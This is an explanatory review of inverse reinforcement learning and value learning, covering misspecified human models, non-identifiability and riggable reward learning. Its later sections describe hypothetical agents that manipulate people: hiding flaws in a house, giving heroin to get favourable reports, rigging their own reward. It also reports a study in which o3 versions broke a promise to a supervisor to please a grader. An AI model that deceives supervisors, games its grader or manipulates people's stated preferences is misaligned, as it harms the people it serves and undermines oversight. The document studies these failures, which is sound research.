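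Even an agent that gets all this right and has unlimited data can't work out everything it needs in order to help. Skalse and Abate proved that, in almost any environment where every episode ends, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour fits several reward functions, and someone who discounts exponentially would act differently depending on which of these they had. So an agent that wants to do what Alice would do if she were more patient can't learn what that is just by watching her.

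### Options the person never considered

To interpret a choice, an agent needs to know what the alternatives were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

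Suppose a shopper buys a flashy packet on each of ten trips, having seen no other packet. The robot starts out considering "likes flashy packets" and "likes good value" equally likely, and assumes that people pick what they prefer 80% of the time. Each purchase multiplies the odds for flashy packets by 4, so after ten trips they are about a million to 1. The odds should have stayed at 1 to 1, because the shopper would have bought the packet with either preference.

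The same kind of error can be harmless. If the shopper sees both packets and takes the cheap one, while the robot thinks there was also a third, even smaller and more expensive, the robot will still conclude that the shopper likes good value. The shopper would have made the same choice had the third packet been there. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would choose the same thing from the real options as from the imagined ones, and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse, the error does no harm on average, because for every case in which it hurts, there is a reverse case in which it helps by the same amount.

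They tested other cases in simulations where a robot learned from a person's route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot's prior always included the true reward function. They measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. They tried 24 cases of each class of error, and the median loss was zero for every class, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its route. The averages varied much more. When the best route was among both the real and the imagined options, and one set contained the other, the average loss was 0.04 if the robot imagined too few options and −0.04 if it imagined too many.

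The worst results came when the robot wrongly believed the person could take the best route, and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. The average loss was about 2.1, and the largest was 24.7. In one such case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot thought the person had rejected several shorter and safer routes, so it concluded that they wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

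Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure what options a person has should assume a large set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. The peanut example shows the limits of this advice, since the robot's mistake there was to imagine an option that the shopper didn't have. Freedman and colleagues also point out that when someone picks an option the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its model is wrong and switch to some safe behaviour, but it gets no such warning when the shopper buys the flashy packet.

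### When better models mean better inferences

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave a pessimistic answer for the worst case and an optimistic one for cases they consider more typical. They studied a learner that picks the single reward function that best explains the data, and assumed that the data would identify the true one if the human model were right. They measured the human model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour.

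In the worst case, an arbitrarily small divergence between the assumed model and the person's actual behavior can ruin the inference. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether the person likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high numbers (θ near 1). The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But the person may have θ near 0 and greatly overrate a narrow range of actions around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts for θ near 0. Hong and colleagues proved that one can construct a person like this for any data and any assumed model, as long as actions vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest possible, so it has no limit if rewards are unbounded.

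The construction resembles the spike that Cross and colleagues added to a utility function and is just as contrived, because the bias has to sit exactly on the actions the learner happened to see. The actions in the sliver are the person's most likely ones only in the sense that their probability density is highest, and the sliver is so narrow that the person would almost never choose anything in it.

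Hong and colleagues' positive theorem excludes such people by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as θ changes, an action that has begun to lose its appeal never regains it, and that the probabilities of actions respond to θ by at least some minimum amount, c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the average is over possible sets of data, and the divergence counts only the situations that the person actually gets into. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The condition sounds natural, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. It can still fail in very simple settings, however. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

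They also derived limits on the divergence when a person is short-sighted or misjudges what actions lead to. These limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. Their grid experiments used five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. With those values, the limit is 500 for a person whose real discount factor is 0.97. The reward they were trying to infer lay between 1 and 4, so a limit of 500 excludes nothing unless c is very large.

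Their experiments are more encouraging. On three grids, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning the game. In each case, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward.

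They then collected games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the true human behaviour. They started with a model of near-perfect play and mixed in more and more of the imitation, and the estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but in each experiment the learner inferred just one number. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to match, which they can do only when they already have a copy of that behaviour.

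### Which departures are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how a person's behaviour can differ from a standard model of human behaviour before the agent learns the wrong thing. They assumed unlimited data and an agent that finds a reward function that fits the behaviour exactly under its model. The weaker of their two tests of success requires the learned function to have the same best behaviour as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

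The optimality model, one of the three human models examined, assumes that people always choose one of the best actions. An agent that uses it has to treat every slip as deliberate, so it can fail even the weaker test if people depart from the model only slightly.

Boltzmann rationality is a precise version of noisy rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes everything that follows if the person acts well from then on, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. This model allows for much more error. It passes the weaker test whenever the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The absent-minded coffee drinker, who gives the right answer 60% of the time, meets this condition. The polite coffee drinker, the peanut buyer and Alice don't, because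 the action they take most often isn't the best one for them.

On the stronger test, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the learned reward function is then the true one multiplied by a constant. Suppose the robot assumes that people pick the right drink 80% of the time when the difference in value is 2. If someone for whom the difference is 2 picks it 94% of the time, the robot will infer a difference of 4. It will still serve the right drink, but the wrong scale matters when it compares the drink's value with something it didn't learn from the person's choices. For example, if the designer has fixed the penalty for asking a question at 0.1, the robot will ask too many questions.

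The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. To pass the stronger test, an agent using this model can be wrong only about the weight of the bonus. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors that the weaker test allows. The rule that worked for Boltzmann rationality doesn't apply here, because a person who fits this model may often choose an inferior action.

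### A slightly wrong discount rate

All three models also need a discount factor and the transition dynamics, which describe what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that if either is wrong at all, the learned reward function may have a different best behaviour from the true one. This requirement is demanding because estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate supposed at the time that small errors would still give a roughly correct reward function, and left the question for later.

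Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that an agent that is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics can't be sure of learning a reward function close to the true one. They measured the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank all behaviours in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. The function the agent learns may be 0.5 or more from the true one, and unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart.

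Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 1, or walk through the park in two steps, each worth 0. They go straight home. The agent assumes their discount factor is 0.95. A second reward function adds 95 to the first step through the park and subtracts 100 from the second. The agent still calculates the park's value as 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so it predicts the same behaviour from both reward functions and may learn either. But the person's real discount factor is 0.90, so under the second function the park is worth 95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5, which is more than going home. If the two changes were a hundred times larger, the park would be worth 500.

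Errors about the results of actions have a similar effect. If the agent thinks that a lever has two equally likely results, it can't distinguish a reward function that gives 0 for both from one that gives 100 for the first and −100 for the second. If the first result really has a probability of 60%, the second function makes pulling the lever worth 60 − 40 = 20.

An agent that also plans with a factor of 0.95 in the same surroundings will still go straight home, because its two mistakes cancel out. But an agent that only had to repeat what people do in familiar surroundings could copy them and wouldn't need a reward function. Hong and colleagues make the related point that some new environments greatly magnify small errors in a reward function. They could therefore put a limit only on the error in the function itself, not on the harm an agent would do with it.

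### Why the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues agree with Skalse and Abate that models of human behaviour will always contain errors. But Hong and colleagues consider their results hopeful, while Skalse and Abate call theirs a serious challenge to inferring what people want from how they behave. Much of the difference comes from what they count as success. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single counterexample rules it out. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem is about the average over possible data for one true reward function.

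Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate, using the squared distance between the numbers that describe two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that two functions can be close in this sense and still rank everything in opposite orders. A person who very slightly prefers tea and one who very slightly prefers coffee behave almost identically, yet on Skalse and Abate's scale they are as far apart as possible. They used cases like this to prove that, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. Excluding reward functions whose values are all very small doesn't help, because a function can contain large values that don't affect which behaviour is better.

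Each measure suits a different purpose. If the person hardly cares which drink they get, confusing tea with coffee does little harm, and a measure that counts this as total failure is too strict. If the agent will optimise the learned function powerfully, the ranking matters more than the size of the utilities.

Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. The park and the lever cause trouble precisely because many functions fit equally well. They further object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether people normally satisfy strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that relying on their theorem where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

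A value learner has a prior, which the worst-case theorems leave out. In the park example, an agent whose prior favours small numbers will choose rewards of 0 and 0 over 95 and −100. Skalse and Abate accept that focusing on likely reward functions, such as simple ones, could remove some of the counterexamples, but they add that the designer would then have to make sure the true function was among those left.

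*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) frames the practical problem as how much error designers must remove from a human model before they can trust what an agent infers with it. Learning from examples how behaviour reflects rewards can reduce this error, as in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which doesn't assume that people choose well.

### People who are still finding out what they like

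Most models of human choice assume that people keep choosing in the same way while the agent watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. An agent that assumed this person's early choices showed what they like best would misjudge their taste.

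Suppose first that the agent knows only that the person improves: the average reward they miss per choice shrinks towards zero. The agent can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that they want whatever they last chose in the same situation. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, for any method of inference, there is some learner for whom the agent's error about the rest of the reward function never goes away. For example, if the person settles on thrillers and none are available one evening, the agent may not know whether to offer a comedy or a horror film.

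The agent can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Suppose the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and their estimates of how much they like each kind of film gradually become accurate. If they end up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, the agent can infer that a thriller is worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more to them than a comedy, and a comedy ln 3, or about 1.1, more than a horror film. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that estimates based on these frequencies become accurate over time, even though the frequencies include the person's early, ill-informed choices. The proof holds only if the agent knows β and the person's mistakes follow the formula. Someone who picks horror films to please a friend would mislead this agent, as the polite coffee drinker misled the robot.

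## Is it enough to predict people accurately?

The robot misunderstood the polite coffee drinker because its human model was wrong. Improving the model until its predictions match what people do is not enough to fix this. The person wanted coffee but said "tea" 60% of the time, and a model of someone who wants tea and slips 40% of the time predicts exactly that.

Steinhardt describes the difficulty in terms of latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes. We can observe what a shopper buys, but the shopper's utility function is latent. Economists can predict purchases with a reduced-form model, which goes straight from the circumstances to the purchase, or a structural model, which goes from the circumstances to a utility function and from there to the purchase. A value learner needs a structural model, because a reduced-form model has no utility function to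 maximise. But the usual methods of fitting a model check only whether it predicts purchases correctly. If the model's assumptions are false, it may pass that check even though its utility function doesn't match what the shopper wants.

Steinhardt mentions timber auctions as a case where this matters. Suppose a timber lot is worth 100 to a bidder, who bids 80 because the winner pays their own bid. An analyst who assumes that people bid what a lot is worth to them will infer a value of 80 and correctly predict a bid of 80 for the next similar lot. Then the seller changes the rules so that the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidder no longer has a reason to bid low and offers 100, but the analyst still expects 80.

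Steinhardt's partial remedy is to require a model to predict people well in many different settings, including ones that have never occurred. The model then has to get right any feature of a utility function that would change what someone does in one of those settings. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody can observe what people do in settings that never occur. A commenter adds that predictions about such settings also depend on a model, which can itself be wrong.

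An agent that only has to imitate people doesn't need to know their values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a result that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as tidiness and quiet. If an agent produces the same expected total of each feature as an expert, it earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. But matching the totals doesn't reveal the weights, so a cleaning robot that has copied its owner in this way won't know whether the owner would like a faster but louder vacuum cleaner.

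### A hundred days of dull work

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of 99 dull days followed by an important goal. The hypothesis that the person enjoys dull jobs is about 1.8 times as likely as a model that includes the goal but gives each day's action a probability of only 0.94. That probability would have to be nearly 0.95 for the two to be equally likely. More records of the same kind widen the gap, and after ten such projects the odds in favour of "enjoys dull jobs" are more than 350 to 1.

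The two hypotheses make different predictions when a short-cut to the goal appears. Suppose the model in which the person wants the goal gives a probability of 0.94 that they take the short-cut, and the model in which they enjoy the work gives 0.01. Seeing them take a short-cut on a single day then multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 94, which is far more than enough to outweigh a whole project's evidence for the wrong hypothesis. But an agent that organises the person's work, and already believes that they enjoy it, has no reason to offer them a short-cut. The agent in the example about circular choices likewise never offered the pair of options that would have revealed its mistake.

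Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, which requires a way to identify them. They also consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than in their example. Someone studying for an exam spends more time on weak topics and looks up past papers, so a model that includes the exam should predict these details better. They find this reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but models with trees built in predicted the next word worse than models that treated text as a plain sequence, because the trees mattered mainly in unusual cases. Similarly, a person's goals may visibly affect only a small share of what they do.

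### The smoker

An agent might predict a person's behaviour correctly in every setting and still be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the harm, or may expect to start again whatever happens. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many settings. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments, because they know about addiction and doubt that he values smoking at all. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not find a person's true values even with data from infinitely many randomly chosen settings.

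Whether Bob's case is a counterexample to Steinhardt's remedy depends on which settings count. In one possible setting, Bob has a month to talk to doctors and try life without cigarettes before he decides whether to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans note that several writers treat choices made after this kind of reflection as a good guide to what someone values. An agent that could predict those choices would have learned something about Bob's values. But it would first need a rule for telling them apart from the other choices Bob might make, and nobody has turned the idea into an algorithm that is both practical and safe.

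*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a test like Steinhardt's to language models. It estimates the models' preferences together with the flaws in their decision-making, and checks the estimates on choices not used in the fitting. The estimated preferences differed from the ones the researchers had intended the language models to have, and generally predicted the new choices better, even when the model using the intended preferences could also adjust for flawed decisions. This is good evidence that the estimates describe how the language models choose, but the same method might well conclude that Bob prefers to smoke.

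### A puzzle and a house

An agent can even predict people perfectly and then ignore those predictions when it interprets what they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers who worked out the example about circular choices gave two more examples of this. In both, the CIRL agent has a correct world model and a prior that gives positive probability to the best reward function, but CIRL requires it to plan and update as if the person played their part in the game perfectly.

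In one example, a person wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but needs a hint. The agent knows the solution and knows that the person is stuck. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person wanting to solve the puzzle, a solution would be worth 10 to them if they do, and giving a hint has a penalty of 0.1. An agent that took into account that the person is stuck would give the hint, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the CIRL game, though, writing down the solution is one of the person's possible actions, and a perfect player who wanted the puzzle solved would do it without help. The hint would therefore add nothing and incur the 0.1 penalty, so the agent says nothing. When the person gives up, the agent becomes certain that they never wanted to solve the puzzle.

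In the other example, the agent builds a house, and the person either approves it or has it torn down. The agent builds a house without flaws 80% of the time. It can build openly, so the person sees any flaws, or hide the flaws so well that the person never finds them. An approved house is worth 10 if the agent built it openly, and a house that the person tears down is worth 0. The agent is unsure how the person feels about manipulation. Approving a house with hidden flaws is worth −100 to the person if they hate manipulation and 11 if they love it.

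A perfect player who hated manipulation would always tear the manipulative house down, so the agent thinks hiding flaws is worth 0 if the person hates manipulation and 11 if they love it. Building openly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the person rejects houses with visible flaws. The researchers don't specify a prior, but with their rewards, the agent hides flaws only if it already thinks there is more than an 8/11 chance, about 73%, that the person loves manipulation. At 75%, it expects hiding them to be worth 0.75 × 11 = 8.25. But real people can't see the hidden flaws, so they approve the house even if they hate manipulation, and hiding the flaws is really worth 0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 100 = −16.75.

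The agent's world model contains this fact, but the agent doesn't use it. After the person approves the house, the agent reasons that a perfect player who hated manipulation would never have approved it. It becomes certain that the person loves manipulation, and it keeps hiding flaws.

### Predicting with one model and interpreting with another

Those agents never used what they knew about people. An agent that uses this knowledge to plan, but not to interpret what people do, can behave even worse. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that a CIRL agent able to predict and manipulate people would make them confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor disagreed and tested the claim with the example of an agent that can give someone heroin.

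The agent first gives the drug or withholds it, and the person then reports whether they like it. The agent interprets the report with a model, Q. Under Q, the person has a 40% chance of liking the drug, and reports are right 80% of the time. Taking the drug is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. Going without is worth 0.

If the agent uses Q for everything, giving the drug is worth

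0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1,

so the agent withholds it. Since Q treats reports as equally reliable with or without the drug, the agent doesn't need to give the drug to learn whether the person likes it.

The same figure comes out if the agent considers each possible report in turn. Q gives "I like it" a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That report would raise the probability that the person likes the drug to 0.32/0.44 = 8/11, and the drug would then be worth

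5 × 8/11 − 5 × 3/11 = 25/11, or about 2.3.

The opposite report has a 0.56 chance of occurring. That report would lower the probability to 0.08/0.56 = 1/7, and the drug's expected value would be 5 × 1/7 − 5 × 6/7 = −25/7, or about −3.6. The average over the two reports is 0.44 × 25/11 − 0.56 × 25/7 = 1 − 2 = −1, as before.

Suppose the agent has a second model, P, which predicts what people will do. P correctly predicts that anyone who takes heroin will say they like it. The agent plans with P but still interprets reports with Q, so it is certain that it will hear "I like it" and conclude that the drug was worth 2.3. It gives the drug because it assigns a lower value to withholding it. It would do so even if P gave that report a probability of only 62%, because the break-even point is 11/18, or about 61%.

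A report that everyone makes carries no information about who likes the drug, so the probability should have stayed at 0.4 and the value at −1. The agent knows in advance which way the evidence will move its beliefs, which can't happen to a consistent Bayesian.

### Would anyone build such an agent?

Taylor and Paul Christiano objected that CIRL does not work this way. A proper Bayesian agent uses the same model to predict what people will do and to interpret what they have done. If the model includes the fact that everyone who takes heroin praises it, the agent will learn nothing from the praise, and if the model leaves this out, the agent can't plan to exploit that fact. Christiano could not think of any Bayesian agent between these two cases that would manipulate people in this way.

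He traced this to conservation of expected evidence, a general property of Bayesian updating. Whatever the agent plans to do, the average of its possible posteriors equals its prior. To have this property, a value learner must treat the person's values as settled before its first action and unaffected by anything it does. CIRL meets this condition because θ is fixed at the start. Christiano thought a designer could lose the property either by writing the update rule directly, without deriving it from a model of how values lead to behaviour, or by letting the agent's actions determine the values.

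Using a single model removes the incentive to manipulate, but a wrong model can still lead to the same result by accident. Taylor agreed that an agent that sees someone ask for more heroin will conclude that they like it. Suppose people can report on the drug only after trying it. Under Q, a trial dose is worth −1 and has a 0.44 chance of leading to a favourable report, which would make each later dose worth 25/11. Each possible later dose adds 0.44 × 25/11 = 1 to the expected value of the trial, so the trial looks worthwhile if two or more could follow. The agent gives the first dose to find out whether the person likes it, hears that they do, and keeps giving it.

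Armstrong replied that one model with fixed values can also justify the drug, provided that a utility function may depend on circumstances. Suppose the agent assumes that people are perfectly rational. It observes that people who have been forced to take heroin ask for more, and that others don't. A utility function that values heroin only after someone has forced it on the person fits both observations. The agent then has accurate predictions, a single model, and values that it can't alter, and it may still conclude that forcing heroin on people does them good. Armstrong gave a similar example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are as happy as can be. An agent that assumes perfect rationality will conclude that the person enjoys being threatened. (Such cases are examples of a wider problem, that different combinations of values and biases can predict the same behaviour.)

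Armstrong also thought it hard to ensure that the agent's actions can't affect the values it is trying to learn. He said that most value-learning proposals failed to ensure this, and that he had not yet seen a decent Bayesian one. Christiano agreed that it is very difficult to specify how behaviour depends on preferences, but said that critics should then attack the human model directly. He did not see how adding a second model would help.

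Taylor and Christiano's objection is correct for an ideal Bayesian agent, and it suggests that deliberate manipulation results from bad design. But designers can easily make this mistake. They often train one system to estimate what people want from their feedback, and another to act so that the estimate comes out high. If the second system learns something about people that the first hasn't learned, it can exploit the difference, as the agent with P and Q did.

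### Learning that the agent can't influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a precise condition for a learning process that an agent can't manipulate. In their framework, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability for every complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment μ alone, such that

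P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the environments the agent considers possible. The history then affects the agent's beliefs about R only by telling it which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, and gives 10 where the doctor's gives 1. If the parents always agree, their shared view is a fact about the world that the child can discover by asking either of them, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change the reward function it expects to end up with.

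A child who knows that the parents disagree will ask the mother, even if asking her has a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because this yields 10 − 1 = 9 by the banker's standard instead of 1 by the doctor's. Yet asking the father would have been better by either standard, since it avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under all its reward functions, and that any riggable process can lead to such losses under some relabeling of its reward functions.

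An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is 1 if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Either way there is an even chance that the reward will favour white, so the expected reward function is the same and the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

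Armstrong and colleagues also described a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

They tested this on a small grid, where an agent could visit either parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. Each move had a penalty of 0.1. The corrected agent took the right career to be whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When the agents knew that both parents would say "doctor", the corrected agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The ordinary agent avoided asking because the answer would have replaced its even mixture of reward functions with the harder one.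 It took the money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was worth −0.1 under the correct reward function. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It earned 2.45 on average, while the corrected agent earned 5.0.

The agent with P and Q has a riggable learning process, because it can raise the expected probability that the person likes heroin by giving them some. The agent that uses Q for everything has an uninfluenceable process, but it may still give heroin after an unbiased trial. So the condition prevents an agent from choosing its evidence to suit itself, but doesn't make its interpretation of the evidence correct. In the grid experiment, the mother's answer was correct by definition.

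The condition is also hard to meet in practice. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can change while the agent is running to be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent". The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are nearly unriggable but easier to specify and change.

### When the grader and the developers disagree

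Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores the model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to score well, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Developers watching such a model, like a value learner watching a person, see the behaviour but not the aim behind it.

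In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's, because a model that read only about the grader might assume that users and developers wanted the same thing.

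The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the task only by using it. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

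They also tried coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set two of those three against each other. Training that taught two other models to cheat on programming tests by editing the test files raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

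A model that sides with the grader resembles the agent with P and Q in one respect. The grader's scores, like Q, are a fallible interpretation of what people want, and the model uses its knowledge of the grader to get a good score. But o3 has no explicit prior over human utility functions, and nobody designed it to maximise a posterior estimate of them. It deceived the supervisor by making a promise and breaking it, but the researchers' documents had already specified what the grader and the company leaders wanted. The agent with P and Q, however, caused the report that it then treated as evidence. The results show that training can widen the gap between pleasing a grader and doing what people want, but they don't test whether a Bayesian value learner would have the same fault.

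The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. The late version of o3 was already breaking its promise about as often before it read any of them, so the large gap comes mainly from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. The second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader once the grader could no longer affect that aim.

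## Could the agent learn how people choose and what they want at the same time?

If the designer doesn't know how people choose, the agent could try to learn that too. Its prior would then cover pairs of a utility function and a human model. Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 1/4 to the polite coffee drinker and 3/4 to a tea drinker who slips 40% of the time. The person is in fact the polite coffee drinker, so the truth has plenty of prior probability.

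The robot still can't tell which pair is correct, because both predict the same answers. After a thousand answers, the odds remain 3 to 1 for tea, so the robot keeps serving tea.

The robot could tell these two pairs apart by putting down the teapot, since the coffee drinker would then have no reason to be polite. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent can't always settle such questions by watching people, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

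### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner serves as the human model and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The agent can observe the policy, p(R), but not p or R separately.

Suppose someone takes tea whenever they can choose between tea and coffee. At least three pairs produce this policy:

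- The person prefers tea, and the planner picks the best option.
- The person prefers coffee, and the planner picks the worst option.
- The person doesn't care, and the planner picks tea whatever the reward function is.

Similar pairs exist for any policy. If a planner p and a reward function R fit someone's behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that treats −R exactly as p treats R. A planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of its reward function fits when paired with any reward function. Complete knowledge of the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

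They then use a "no free lunch" theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the agent could do. The regret of a plan is the amount by which its reward falls short of the best plan's. For any plan the agent chooses, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, serving tea risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin halves this to an average of 1, and the robot can do no better because nothing it has observed rules out the bad case.

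### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Solomonoff's prior favours shorter programs. The hypothesis that a person always does the opposite of what they want sounds complicated, so one might expect such a prior to give it very little weight.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this by comparing program lengths. Running a planner on a reward function produces the person's policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. No pair that fits the behaviour can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that program. One has a planner that follows the policy and ignores the reward function, with every reward set to 0. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.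 A third makes those rewards negative and has the planner always take the lowest. All three are within a small number of bits, c, of the shortest pair that fits the behaviour.

The true pair also has to record which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad each mistake is. Suppose the policy takes a million bits, an absurd pair adds 100, and the true pair adds 1,000. The prior then favours the absurd pair by 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1. Since both pairs predict the same behaviour, no evidence will change those odds.

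Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to specify the size of each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which Allais choices were rational. So a description of someone's mistakes seems to contain information that isn't in their behaviour.

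Part of the result holds without the conjecture. Even if the shortest description of a person's behaviour included their real wants, the absurd pairs and the true pair with both parts reversed would each be at most c bits longer than that description.

Some of these pairs do more harm than others to an agent that averages over its candidates. A reward function that is 0 everywhere leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, however probable it is. Reversed pairs are worse, because R and −R cancel out if they are equally probable. The agent's behavior then depends on small differences in program length, which vary with the programming language. If the reward function that favors whatever the person does gets the most weight, the agent will want people to keep acting exactly as they do now, even when they are making mistakes.

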